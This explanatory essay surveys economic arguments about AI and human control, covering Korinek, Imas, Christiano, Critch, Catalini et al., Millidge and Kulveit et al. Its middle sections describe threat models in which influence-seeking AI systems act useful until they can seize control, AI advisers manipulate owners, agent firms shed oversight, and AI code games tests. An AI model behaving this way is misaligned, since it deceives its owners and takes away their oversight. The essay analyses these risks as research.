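The last column shows how much of the land people must own for a competitive market to produce each result. When there are 100 people and 300 machines, one more worker of either kind adds 0.2 units, so each worker's labor earns 0.2 units. That exactly covers a machine's upkeep but only a fifth of what a person needs. People get the other 0.8 as rent on their land. Korinek noted that this outcome could mean either that humans own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are free but have no wealth.

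As machines acquire land, output rises and the number of people falls. At the far end of the frontier, where no people remain, the economy is twice as big as it was with 100 people. Korinek called it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand. In his model, maintaining machines uses up goods just as feeding people does, so there is always demand for the output.

His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether a machine's upkeep is derived demand or final demand. If humans own the 300 machines, the electricity is derived demand, because they buy it only so that the machines will earn it back. It becomes final demand if the machines own themselves and buy it for their own benefit. The quantities are the same either way, so nobody could tell from them alone whose wants the economy was serving. The ambiguity disappears when there are no people left, but by then human wants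 have no influence.

Korinek also found that if machines kept getting more productive, wages and the number of humans would fall towards zero in the long run unless at least one of three conditions held. The first is that machines have no property rights, so people keep all the rent. The second is that machines have no use for the resources that go into human goods, such as farmland. The third is that human work is essential to something machines can't do without. Machines needing human customers is not among the conditions. In a second talk that year, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggested that machines might acquire resources inside the market, for example by saving more patiently than people, or outside it by force.

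The next year, Korinek (2019) estimated in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* how much of the US economy already went to machines. He counted consumption, 68% of GDP in the second quarter of 2018, as going to humans, and investment, 18%, as going to machines. He thought the 18% figure was too low because firms record most of their spending on such systems as a running cost. But it is too high in one respect, because investment includes new houses. Where the money does pay for machines, it is derived demand, so it doesn't show that any machine is a final buyer.

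Korinek also compared people's relationship with machines to their relationship with horses. People and horses depended on each other for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms, and he suggested that humans might become useless in the same way. But horses also used resources without having any purchasing power. They ate large amounts of oats, which farmers bought for as long as the horses' work was worth the expense.

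In a December 2025 lecture, Korinek argued that landowners had the power for most of history because land was scarce and workers were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made workers the scarce input, and their living standards rose about twentyfold. AI could end that scarcity, because anyone who wants more labour could build another server farm. He suggested estimating how fast such an economy might grow by asking how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves, which is close to what von Neumann calculated. He repeated that the economy doesn't need human demand and could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", though he didn't think people want this.

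People could delegate everything to machines and still own it all. The economy would then run "by the machines," but it would run "for the machines" only if some machines had wants that counted in the market.

### Whether an AI can be a final consumer

People argued about this in 2025 under a post by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes had claimed that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI that could found companies, do research and operate robots on its own. He thought economists tend to picture such systems as equipment, when they would behave more like a new and fast-growing population. As a real example of a factory that copies itself, he cited the cyanobacterium, which can double in a day using sunlight and common materials, without any customers.

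One reader cited Say's law, the principle that people pay for goods with what they earn by producing other goods, and asked where the extra demand in Byrnes's scenario would come from. Byrnes answered that demand and production both grow when the human population grows, and that the same would be true of AI systems. A commenter replied that humans can engage in final consumption, meaning that they buy things without planning to make money from them later, and asked how an AI would do that.

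Byrnes offered two thought experiments. In the first, AI systems want films, cars and smartphones, just as people do, so they make good customers. In the second, they want to complete ambitious projects, such as curing cancer or building galaxy-scale paperclip factories. He thought the economy would work just as well then. Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year on his rocket company, and if everybody spent their spare money on rockets instead of films, the economy wouldn't collapse.

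The commenter said that this missed the distinction. A purchase counts as final consumption because of the buyer's intention, so rockets can be either final or intermediate goods. Bezos can spend his own money on them without expecting a return. But if every large listed company announced it was putting all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would have to write down the companies' value, and the economy would collapse. An AI that spends its owners' money badly makes them poorer. To count as a new consumer, it would need spending preferences independent of theirs, and the commenter wanted to see an argument that AI systems would have them.

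Byrnes considered this only a matter of accounting. Where slavery was legal, he wrote, the food slaveholders gave enslaved people presumably counted as an input, like fuel for a tractor. If a system with a different legal name but the same effects replaced slavery, the food would become final consumption and measured GDP would jump, even though nothing real had changed. He thought it would be more useful to ask how many AI systems there were and what they were doing.

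Byrnes was right that the robot and steel companies grow by 25% a period whatever an accountant calls their purchases. But if the workers in his example had become free in fact as well as in name, they could have spent their wages on something else, and their employers would have had less say over what farms and workshops produced. Final demand requires that freedom, and an AI agent doesn't have it if its owner sets the budget and can cancel it at any time.

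The same distinction applies to his second thought experiment. An AI that spends money on cancer research because its owner wants a cure is still acting on the owner's demand, while one that builds paperclip factories no human wants is adding demand of its own.

### An island where the owners have had enough

If humans stay the only final buyers, a highly automated economy could have the opposite problem. It might be able to make far more than the people with money want.

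In 2026 the economist Alex Imas worked through a model of this in the essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* The essay opens with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. The owners provide nets and ladders, and the workers do the fishing and picking and spend everything they earn. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more.

Somebody invents nets that fish by themselves. The fishermen move to the coconut groves, and they may even be better off because fish are now cheap. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the ten owners want only 200 between them, so the machines produce only 200.

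The model itself depends on how much of an extra dollar of income people spend, which economists call the marginal propensity to consume. In Imas's example it is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. Workers start with 60% of all income, so on average people spend this much of each extra dollar:

(0.60 × 0.9) + (0.40 × 0.2) = 0.62

They also spend a baseline amount of 38 regardless of income. The first version of the model has no investment, so output (Y) equals what people spend:

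Y = 38 + 0.62Y, so Y = 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

Then AI takes over nearly all the work. Labour's share falls to 5% and prices fall by 30%. Lower prices raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have nearly as much as they want. Most income now goes to owners, so average spending out of an extra dollar falls to:

(0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.2) = 0.235

Output is then 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52. It has roughly halved, even though the economy could produce more than ever. Before the change, each dollar spent became income for someone who then spent 62 cents of it, and so on, until the original dollar had led to $2.63 of spending. Now it leads to $1.31.

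The calculation leaves out what happens to owners' savings. Extra savings normally push interest rates down until firms borrow the money and invest it. Imas therefore added investment to the model, starting at 15% of output. To keep output at 100 after wages collapsed, investment would have to rise above 50%. He argued that interest rates might not be able to fall far enough for that, because firms that expect few customers have little reason to invest. In that case output would drop to about 37.

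Von Neumann's economy reinvests everything beyond necessities and never runs short of demand, because every factory's output is an input for another factory. Imas's firms, by contrast, build a factory only if they expect people to buy its output. If the island's owners enjoyed watching machines multiply, they could keep every machine busy.

Imas thinks it unlikely that AI will shrink the economy. He argues that labour's share would probably fall less, and more slowly, than in his example, because people keep an advantage in work that requires trust or physical presence, or where the law requires human judgement. People also keep finding new things to want. Earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and rich owners might spend heavily on AI companions or on living longer. Governments would also probably act before output fell. He favours a public investment fund that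 pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does.

US experience gives his second reason some support. In his example, with the same small rise in baseline spending, a fall in labour's share from 60% to 53% would cut output from 100 to about 93. Labour's share in US nonfarm business has fallen further since the 1980s, from about 62% to 53%, yet the economy has grown a great deal. But the fall took about forty years, which gave people time to find new things to buy. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if wages collapsed within a few years.

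The result depends heavily on how close people are to having enough. Even with labour's share at 5%, output would stay at 100 if baseline spending doubled. Imas gives the example of lighting, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People didn't use 40,000 times as much light, but they spent the money on other things. Alexander imagined a vast economy with only a few billion human customers and expected it to serve increasingly wasteful tastes, such as fetching glacier water from Pluto. This would keep the machines running but wouldn't help islanders with no income.

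Human savings may matter too. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the economy's machines. As software becomes more durable, firms need fewer programmers. Wages eventually fall, the young save less, and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. The robot and steel companies wouldn't have this problem, because they reinvest their own output instead of relying on people's savings.

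### Goals and money

Korinek's machines can keep an economy going without people because the machines use resources for themselves. Imas's economy shrinks because only people want things, and the people with money want little more than they already have. His figures can also be used to work out what would happen if some AI systems had goals and money of their own.

Suppose that AI systems receive 52% of all income, human owners get 43% and workers get 5%. The AI systems spend 90 cents of each extra dollar on things they want for their own sake, such as enormous prime numbers. Average spending out of an extra dollar is then:

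(0.05 × 0.9) + (0.52 × 0.9) + (0.43 × 0.2) ≈ 0.60

With baseline spending at 40, output returns to 100. If all the baseline spending is human, people buy about 53 units, compared with 52 when there were no AI buyers. The AI systems buy the other 47. GDP would recover completely, but almost all of the extra output would go to the AI systems.

AI systems would need both goals and money of their own to replace human buyers. A farm horse wanted oats, but the farmer had the money, so wanting oats didn't help the horse once tractors were cheaper. Luna may like books about AI, but it can keep stocking them only while its owners accept the cost. If an AI system managed half the world's wealth but spent all of it as its human owners wished, the demand would still come from humans.

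An AI system might not need to legally own anything for its preferences to influence what the economy produces. If a system ran a fund, had its own goals and was too hard to replace, it could spend the fund's money on computers to search for primes, even while people owned every share. The national accounts would probably record those computers as ordinary business investment.

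## From 2019: why competition might push firms to hand decisions to AI

Two essays from 2019 and 2021 describe how business decisions that each made sense at the time could leave owners with an AI system that puts other goals, such as searching for primes, ahead of earning them money. Few owners would knowingly hand a fund to such a system.

### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, uses the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less if the goal is for Bob to work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he got it right. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, because software can try a huge number of strategies.

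Similarly, reducing reported crimes is different from preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is different from increasing their effective control over resources. In each case, people would give AI systems the measurable goal as a stand-in for what they care about. For companies, the stand-in is profit. At first, a company raises its profit mostly by making things customers want, but Christiano thought the most profitable strategies would eventually consist mainly of manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

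People would notice some of these problems and correct the measures. But this would get harder as the economy became more complex, and eventually people would need AI to make the corrections too. That AI would have its own measurable goal. Christiano expected countries that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily.

This gives firms a reason to delegate, but their profits still belong to their shareholders. Profit is also harder to fake than most measures, because shareholders can ask for it in cash. A company whose software only makes its accounts look good will eventually have nothing to pay out. Competition therefore tends to favour software that makes owners richer, even if they don't understand how.

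Christiano worried that shareholders would try to change the world with their profits while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. Suppose a shareholder gives an AI adviser $1 million a year to improve public debate. The adviser could fund local newspapers, or it could spend $100,000 on reports and events that leave her equally satisfied. If she picks advisers by how satisfied she feels, the cheaper approach wins. She still owns her shares, but her money doesn't have the effect she wanted. A rival adviser could win her business by getting better results, but only if she could tell that they were better.

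The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence could gain it by performing well, since people give more work to systems that seem useful. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do what people intend before they are sophisticated enough to fake it.

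Influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful until people depended on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, the systems would gain more by taking control than by staying useful. The reply about profit is weaker here, because investors see only the profits a company has already made. A company whose software would empty the accounts at the first safe opportunity can have the same ten-year record as one whose software never would. Investors would learn to avoid such software if the thefts came early and one at a time, but they would learn too late if the thefts all came together.

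Christiano was describing what he thought failure would look like, but in a comment under the essay he wrote that his median expectation was that people would get AI systems to do what people intend well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore doubted that an economy only partly under human control would last long.

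### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which no single person or AI system causes the disaster. The story centres on a network of automated companies that Critch called the production web. The table below divides his first version into steps and adds whether the owners could still stop the process at each one. Critch gives the answer only for the last two steps, and the other answers are inferences.

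| Step | What happens | Could the owners still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and managers let it direct their staff. | Yes, easily |
| 2 | Companies without the software fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives. | Yes, but a company that stops alone loses business |
| 3 | Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from companies outside the web. | Yes, at a growing cost |
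| 4 | The software learns to upgrade itself. Software and robots replace nearly all the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. | Yes, until the workers leave |
| 5 | The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they do. | Probably only by acting together |
| 6 | Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. | Perhaps together, if they could agree that they should |
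| 7 | People realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, but the facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. | No |
| 8 | Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out. | No |

The fourth step is a company's last good opportunity to reverse course alone. Until then, its board can switch off the software and put people who know the business back in charge. Afterwards, it would have to hire and train a whole workforce while its competitors carried on. Joint action might work for somewhat longer, because if all the owners stopped together, none would lose customers to a rival. But by then the companies would be selling people plenty of cheap goods. Critch pointed out that this would also make it hard to bring an antitrust case against them, because such cases depend mainly on whether a company's conduct harms consumers.

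On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people might eventually be unable to reverse this kind of delegation, both because they would have no other way of running things and because the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

Critch told the story several ways, all with the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch compared the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. In the same way, if one company refuses to automate, another will take its customers. He concluded that fixing or shutting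 down particular AI systems wouldn't be enough, and that people would also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

Some readers asked why the shareholders end up with nothing. In the story, this happens because the software's real goals, which it acquired when developers trained it to be good at business, never quite matched the owners'. Competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why they would stop paying their owners. A company that served its shareholders faithfully would also automate everything, join the web and produce as cheaply as possible, but it would pay them the proceeds, and if drinking water ran short, they would spend the money on water.

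In the comments on the post, Critch explained how competition could widen the mismatch. At first, the software running a company meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to stop holding them. Every board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement.

Critch also expected companies that plan only to acquire more resources to outgrow companies that spend some of their resources on people, though this might happen quite slowly. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income that owners reinvest. Some owners reinvest 99%, while others reinvest 95% and live on the rest. By the time the first group is 10,000 times richer than when they started, the second group is about 6,900 times richer. The second group's share of all wealth has shrunk, but they can still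 easily afford necessities such as water.

Only Critch's fastest version clearly involves a change of ownership. A company releases software for creating decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which here are programs that make deals and keep the money they earn. Within five months, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. Within a year, one DAO has used its stock market profits to buy controlling shares in many large property companies. Competition helped the DAO get rich, but it could keep its earnings only because no person had a claim on them. If the law had required every DAO to have human shareholders, those shareholders would ultimately have owned the property companies.

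### When review stops paying for itself

In Critch's scenario, boards stop meeting because oversight is expensive. The earlier example of checking Luna's orders assumed that the shop would bear the full loss from every mistake. A firm has less reason to check when other people bear some of the loss.

A firm gains by reviewing an AI system's work as long as:

c < s × p × L

Here c is the cost of reviewing one unit, p is the chance that the unit contains an error, L is the loss an error causes, and s is the share of that loss the firm must bear. The formula assumes review catches every error. If review catches only half of them, the right-hand side halves.

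Suppose review costs $1 a unit, and 1% of units contain an error that causes a loss of $300. Review then prevents an average loss of $3 per unit. A firm that bears the whole loss keeps review because it spends $1 to save $3, but a firm that bears 20% drops it because it would save only $0.60. Review saves a firm money only if the firm bears more than a third of the loss.

The firm that bears 20% of the loss gains 40 cents a unit by dropping review, while other people lose $2.40. Competition then makes it hard for other firms to keep review, because a careful rival under the same law has costs 40 cents a unit higher. If the law instead makes firms pay for the whole loss, competition favors careful firms, because review costs $1 a unit and a careless firm pays an average of $3 a unit in damages.

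Customers can sometimes discourage firms from dropping human review, as liability law would. If the other 80% of the loss falls on customers, and they can see which products a person has reviewed, they will pay up to $2.40 less for an unreviewed one. The firm would then lose more from the lower price than the 40 cents it saves by dropping review. So liability matters most when the loss falls on outsiders, or when customers can't tell which products were reviewed.

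It can be hard to make firms bear the whole loss. A company with $2 million can't pay for a $100 million accident, so it bears at most 2% of the loss, whatever its legal liability. Compulsory insurance could make it pay for the risk in advance. Delay also shrinks the loss a firm takes into account. If the $300 loss comes only after 20 years, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year treats it as about $45 today, or 45 cents a unit, so it drops review even though it will eventually have to pay in full.

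Liability can keep firms from dropping review too early, but even perfect liability wouldn't keep people reviewing forever. Once errors are rare enough, review costs more than it saves, as it did with Luna's orders, and operating control will pass to AI.

Ownership is better protected, because if an AI system steals from its company or spends money on its own projects, the shareholders bear most of the loss. Owners who care only about profit have reason to keep checking bank accounts and contracts even after they stop checking for harm to other people. This supports the reply that competition favours delegation but not the transfer of ownership. However, the checks protect owners only if whoever does them can recognise theft.

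### Choosing a manager with different goals

Owners usually want a manager, human or AI, to share their goals. Fershtman and Judd showed in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) that when a firm has only a few rivals, its owner may do better with a manager who doesn't. Sklivas reached a similar conclusion in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987).

In Fershtman and Judd's model, two owners care only about profit. Each gives a manager a goal, which can be any mixture of profit and revenue. The managers learn each other's goals and then decide, at the same time, how much to produce.

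Suppose the market price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If the owners run the firms themselves, each firm's most profitable output is (60 − the other firm's output) ÷ 2. Both therefore produce 20, the price is 60, and each owner earns (60 − 40) × 20 = 400.

Now suppose one owner appoints a manager who maximises 0.7 × profit + 0.3 × revenue. Costs reduce profit but not revenue, so this manager gives them 70% of their real weight and behaves as if a unit cost 28 instead of 40. The manager's preferred output is (72 − the other firm's output) ÷ 2.

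| Who pursues the mixed goal | Output of each firm | Price | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| One firm | 28 and 16 | 56 | 448 and 256 |
| Both firms | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

An owner who is alone in appointing such a manager earns 448 instead of 400, because the other firm expects the manager to produce more and cuts its own output. But if both owners do this, each earns 288. If only one of them then went back to pursuing profit, that owner would earn just 256. With these figures, 0.7 is the weight on profit at which neither owner wants to change.

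Consumers gain from this because they buy 48 units instead of 40 and pay 52 for each instead of 60. The total difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay rises by 352, from 800 to 1,152, while the owners lose 224 between them.

The owners are in much the same position as Critch's boards. Each would prefer that both firms pursued profit, but would earn less by being the only one to do so. Each therefore picks the goal that earns the most given the rival's choice, and both end up earning less than if both firms had pursued profit. This complicates the reply that competition selects for profit. Still, the owners keep everything the firms earn, and the managers' extra goal is revenue, which a firm can get only by selling things that people want to buy.

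The strategy works only if the rival knows the manager's goal and believes it. An owner could publish an AI system's instructions, which might be more convincing than a description of a human manager's contract. But the rival must also believe that the owner won't secretly change them. In the middle row of the table, once the rival has settled on an output of 16, the owner would do best to produce 22 and earn 484. A rival that suspected this wouldn't cut its output to 16. An owner can therefore gain by being visibly unable to take the decision back, so competition may push firms both to delegate decisions and to make the delegation hard to revoke.

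The result also depends on the number of firms and how they compete. With ten firms instead of two, the same figures give a weight on profit of about 0.87, and with a hundred it is over 0.98, because no single firm can influence the others much. Fershtman and Judd found that the result reverses when two firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. The owners then discourage their managers from chasing sales, because a rival that expects a firm to keep its price high will charge more too. The owners earn more than they would if both managers pursued profit alone, and consumers pay higher prices. If AI systems set the prices, owners might choose goals for them with the same effect.

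### When automation gets cheaper and checking doesn't

The review condition takes the cost of checking as given. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of having people check it falls slowly or rises.

In the model, automating a task costs its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. Firms automate when this is less than they would pay a person. Checking the result costs:

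wage × time until the outcome is clear ÷ experience

The time matters because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the outcome is clear, which takes milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a venture capital investment. Experience matters because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting. A firm's budget for checking is the most it is willing to spend on it.

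Suppose a firm can pay a person $400 to draft a supply contract. The task has a difficulty of 1,000 and computing power is 2, so automating it would cost $500. The firm employs the person. When computing power doubles to 4, automation costs $250 and the firm switches. If the time is 3 and experience is 4, checking the contract costs 400 × 3 ÷ 4 = $300. The firm's checking budget is $350, so it pays for the check. If experience later falls to 3, checking costs $400 and the firm stops checking.

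Catalini and colleagues place a task in the Safe Industrial Zone if it is cheap to automate and affordable to check, and in the Runaway Risk Zone if it is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. People still do the remaining tasks, only some of which are affordable to check.

Automation can itself reduce experience, because people learn to check work by first doing it. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at the share of time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people spend 40% of their time this way and a tenth of their experience fades each year, it settles at 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4. If AI then takes over a quarter of that work and nothing replaces it, experience gradually falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3. That is enough to move the supply contract from the Safe Industrial Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone, even though the software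 that writes it hasn't changed.

Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others as evidence that this has begun. The study found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This suggests that fewer people are getting early experience in those jobs, but it doesn't yet show that firms are short of people who can check the work. Practice on simulated tasks could replace some of the lost experience, and AI could make such practice much better.

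Experienced people also speed up automation by doing their jobs. When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI system, the correction becomes training data, and the next system's drafts require less of the lawyer's help. An individual lawyer gains little by refusing to make corrections, because a competitor will take the work.

Firms could use AI to check AI very cheaply, but similar systems tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose 1% of contracts contain an error. A checker that misses one error in ten lets through one bad contract for every thousand it checks. If the checker has the same blind spots as the software that wrote the contracts and misses nine errors in ten, it lets through nine. Either way, the firm's records would show that it had checked every contract.

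Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone anyway, as long as a failure would cost the firm itself less than checking does. They expect this to produce a great deal of work that looks fine but isn't. One of their examples is code that passes every test but contains a hidden weakness. Another is a tutoring program that keeps pupils happy by giving them the answers. In the model, the amount of such work is:

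(1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI labour

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI systems follow what people intended. If there are 100 units of AI labour, alignment is 0.8 and people check half the work, 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units go to waste. If AI labour grows tenfold to 1,000 units while people can still check only 50, the waste grows nineteenfold to 0.2 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 190 units. In the model, alignment also gets worse as AI outpaces human checking, unless people put more time into oversight, so the waste could grow faster still.

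This work uses real resources, so it leaves less for people to consume or invest. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a Hollow Economy, in which measured output grows rapidly while people get less and less of what they wanted.

Their main remedy is to make firms liable for more of the damage their AI systems do, so that firms are willing to spend more on checking. If greater liability raised the firm's budget from $350 to $450, it would start checking its supply contracts again. They expect expert checkers to work mainly where failures are expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. They also expect some companies to sell guaranteed results and pay when the AI fails, which would favour companies with a lot of capital. Without liability, careless work drives out careful work because it is cheaper and buyers often can't tell the difference.

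The equations help show how these pressures could reinforce one another, but the numbers in the paper's charts are illustrative, so they don't show how large the problem will be. The model may also exaggerate how much AI changes. Shareholders already appoint human chief executives whose strategies they often can't judge for years. An AI replacement would make things worse only if its mistakes were more frequent, more harmful or more alike across companies. Some difficult work is also easy to check, and Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and predictions of how proteins fold as examples.

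Nobody transfers ownership in this model either. The waste makes owners poorer as a group, so they have a shared interest in paying for more review. Someone who owned every company would also bear any loss that one of them imposed on another. In the earlier example, if the whole $300 loss fell on other companies, that person would spend $1 on review to save $3. Most shareholders own small parts of many companies, so they would have to act together to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues and the researcher Tom Davidson had already disagreed in 2025 about whether owning capital would give people that kind of power.

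## 2024 to 2025: whether owning capital would keep humans in charge

Even if firms hand their decisions to AI, people may still own the firms. In 2024 and 2025 several writers on AI disagreed about how long that ownership would last and how much power it would give people.

### What happened to the landowners

In May 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that owners who contribute nothing except their capital tend to lose their place in a fast-changing economy. His main example was the European aristocracy, a small landowning class that held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within a century or two the aristocrats had at most a minor role, even though they had seemed perfectly placed to own the new factories, canals and railways because these needed huge investments. In many countries this decline happened without violence.

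One reason was that capital changed form. Factories were riskier than farmland, but they paid better and their owners could keep building more of them. Someone who began with a small loan and one mill could reinvest the profits and become richer than a family with thousands of acres. Millidge expected AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps including AI systems themselves, and owning a lot of today's capital might not help people acquire them.

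Investors can protect themselves against this by owning a little of everything, as index funds try to do. Millidge doubted this would work in a period of rapid change, when most growth comes from new firms. A stock market index leaves those firms out until they are large, and the most profitable ones may never need outsiders' money.

He also thought that owners would fail to capture all the value their capital made possible. For example, a landowner who has watched harvests for decades might know that his tenants can each pay at most £100 a year for a field, and charge them that. If a manufacturer then wants a field for a mill that would earn her £1,000 a year, the landowner, who knows nothing about mills, might charge her only £150. She can put the other £850 towards a second mill. In Millidge's AI version, people own the computers and rent them to independent AI agents, which keep whatever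 the owners didn't know to charge for.

Small losses of ownership compound. If people start with all the capital and 1% of their share passes to AI systems each time the economy's capital turns over, people will hold half of it after 69 turnovers. Millidge thought that existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If people lost half their share in each turnover, they would hold about 0.1% after ten.

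But in the Industrial Revolution, the value went to manufacturers rather than landowners. Manufacturers were also human, and the law already allowed them to keep their profits. Humans owned all the capital before and after. Millidge's argument therefore shows that today's owners may lose out, but humanity as a whole would lose out only if AI systems had some way to hold wealth. He conceded that firms have little direct economic reason to build agents that work for their own benefit. He thought such agents would come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy, and he wanted governments to prevent them.

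Millidge's last argument would hold even without leaks. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and investors can usually do little more than stop the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow than human ones, so he thought people might lose practical control long before they lost ownership. He still expected people to live very well for decades or even centuries while their share of the economy shrank.

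### What money could buy

Later in 2024 Rudolf Laine argued that capital would matter more than ever once AI could replace human labour. He wrote that rich people currently find it surprisingly hard to turn money into results, because they can't easily tell who is talented, and the most talented people often care more about their own projects than about a salary. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane with the resources of a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley, who had far more funding. But if the best aircraft designer were an AI system, anyone with enough money could run copies of it, and an investment fund could start hundreds of companies without having to find founders.

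Most people, by contrast, get their money and much of their political influence from work. Workers in an important industry can strike, and soldiers can refuse to support a government. Laine thought states had treated people better since the Industrial Revolution partly because a competitive country needed educated workers and prosperous customers. A state that got its revenue and army from AI would no longer have that reason to treat people well. In his best case, the world would resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone would live comfortably, but hardly anyone could improve their position through their own efforts.

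Millidge expected newcomers to overtake today's owners of capital, while Laine expected that to become almost impossible. Which of them is right depends largely on whether new firms will have anything that established ones can't buy. Samuel Langley lost the race to build an airplane because he couldn't buy the Wright brothers' ability, and he would probably have won if he could have rented a thousand copies of them. In both scenarios, people who own little capital end up with little influence.

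### Why markets have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) argues that markets do not inherently serve human welfare and have done so mainly because they depended on people. Someone in a rich country can easily buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas supply it, mostly for their own benefit. The customer can pay because she does useful work too, which would no longer be true if AI did all the work.

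People also influence the economy on purpose. They boycott companies, go on strike, avoid jobs in industries they disapprove of and give to charity. AI labour would weaken several of these methods. A strike would achieve little if the employer could replace the strikers with software, and an industry that people refuse to work in could use AI instead.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to adopt AI. One is competition, which also drives Critch's production web. Another is that software is easy to copy. A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find people with years of training, while a company that uses AI needs only more computers. This gives investors a reason to prefer businesses that can grow by copying software.

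Governments also regulate and tax human labour much more heavily than AI. Say a worker takes home $40,000 a year but costs her employer $55,000 because of taxes and social security contributions. An AI system that costs $50,000 to run will replace her, even though she was willing to do the job for $40,000. The firm saves $5,000 and the government loses $15,000 in revenue.

The last pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, begins before AI can do the work. Suppose a qualification costs $100,000 and raises earnings by $10,000 a year, or $300,000 over a 30-year career. A student who expects AI to take over the job after six years would expect to get back only $60,000, so she doesn't train. If many students think the same way, employers run short of qualified people and turn to AI sooner, even if the students' forecast was originally too pessimistic.

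These pressures could lead to relative disempowerment during an apparent boom. People might live well on dividends or state payments while more and more of the economy went into enormous computing projects that served no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues regard even this as a huge loss, because people would no longer decide how most of the world's resources were used.

### A hundred units of energy

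They also describe how people in a rich economy could become unable to afford necessities if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could happen even while human spending was rising. In a simple energy market, for example, the supply is fixed at 100 units a year, and buyers receive energy in proportion to what they spend.

| | Human spending | Spending by AI-directed capital | Price per unit | Energy for humans |
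|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $90 | $10 | $1 | 90 units |
| Later | $180 | $1,820 | $20 | 9 units |

People spend twice as much as before and get a tenth as much energy. If they need 20 units to grow food and heat their homes, this costs them $20 at first, which they can easily afford. Later it costs $400, and they have only $180. Their relative disempowerment has become absolute, although nobody has taken anything from them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might be abundant at the same time, because AI would make thinking cheap.

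This result depends on the supply staying fixed. With 9% of all spending, people could still get their 20 units if the supply grew to about 222 units, and 90 units again if it grew to 1,000. Buyers willing to pay twenty times the old price would give firms a strong reason to build power stations, but creating more farmland would be much harder.

Whether people go without energy also depends on who owns the power stations, because the owners receive the $2,000. If people owned them all, they could keep 20 units for themselves and sell the rest. They would be in the same position as the owners of iron ore in Murphy's reply to Alexander. Ownership of the AI-directed capital matters in the same way. If the $1,820 came from data centres that belonged to pension funds, the pensioners would receive the profits and could spend them on energy. People would go without only if the income from energy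 and AI went to AI systems, or to a few people who didn't share it.

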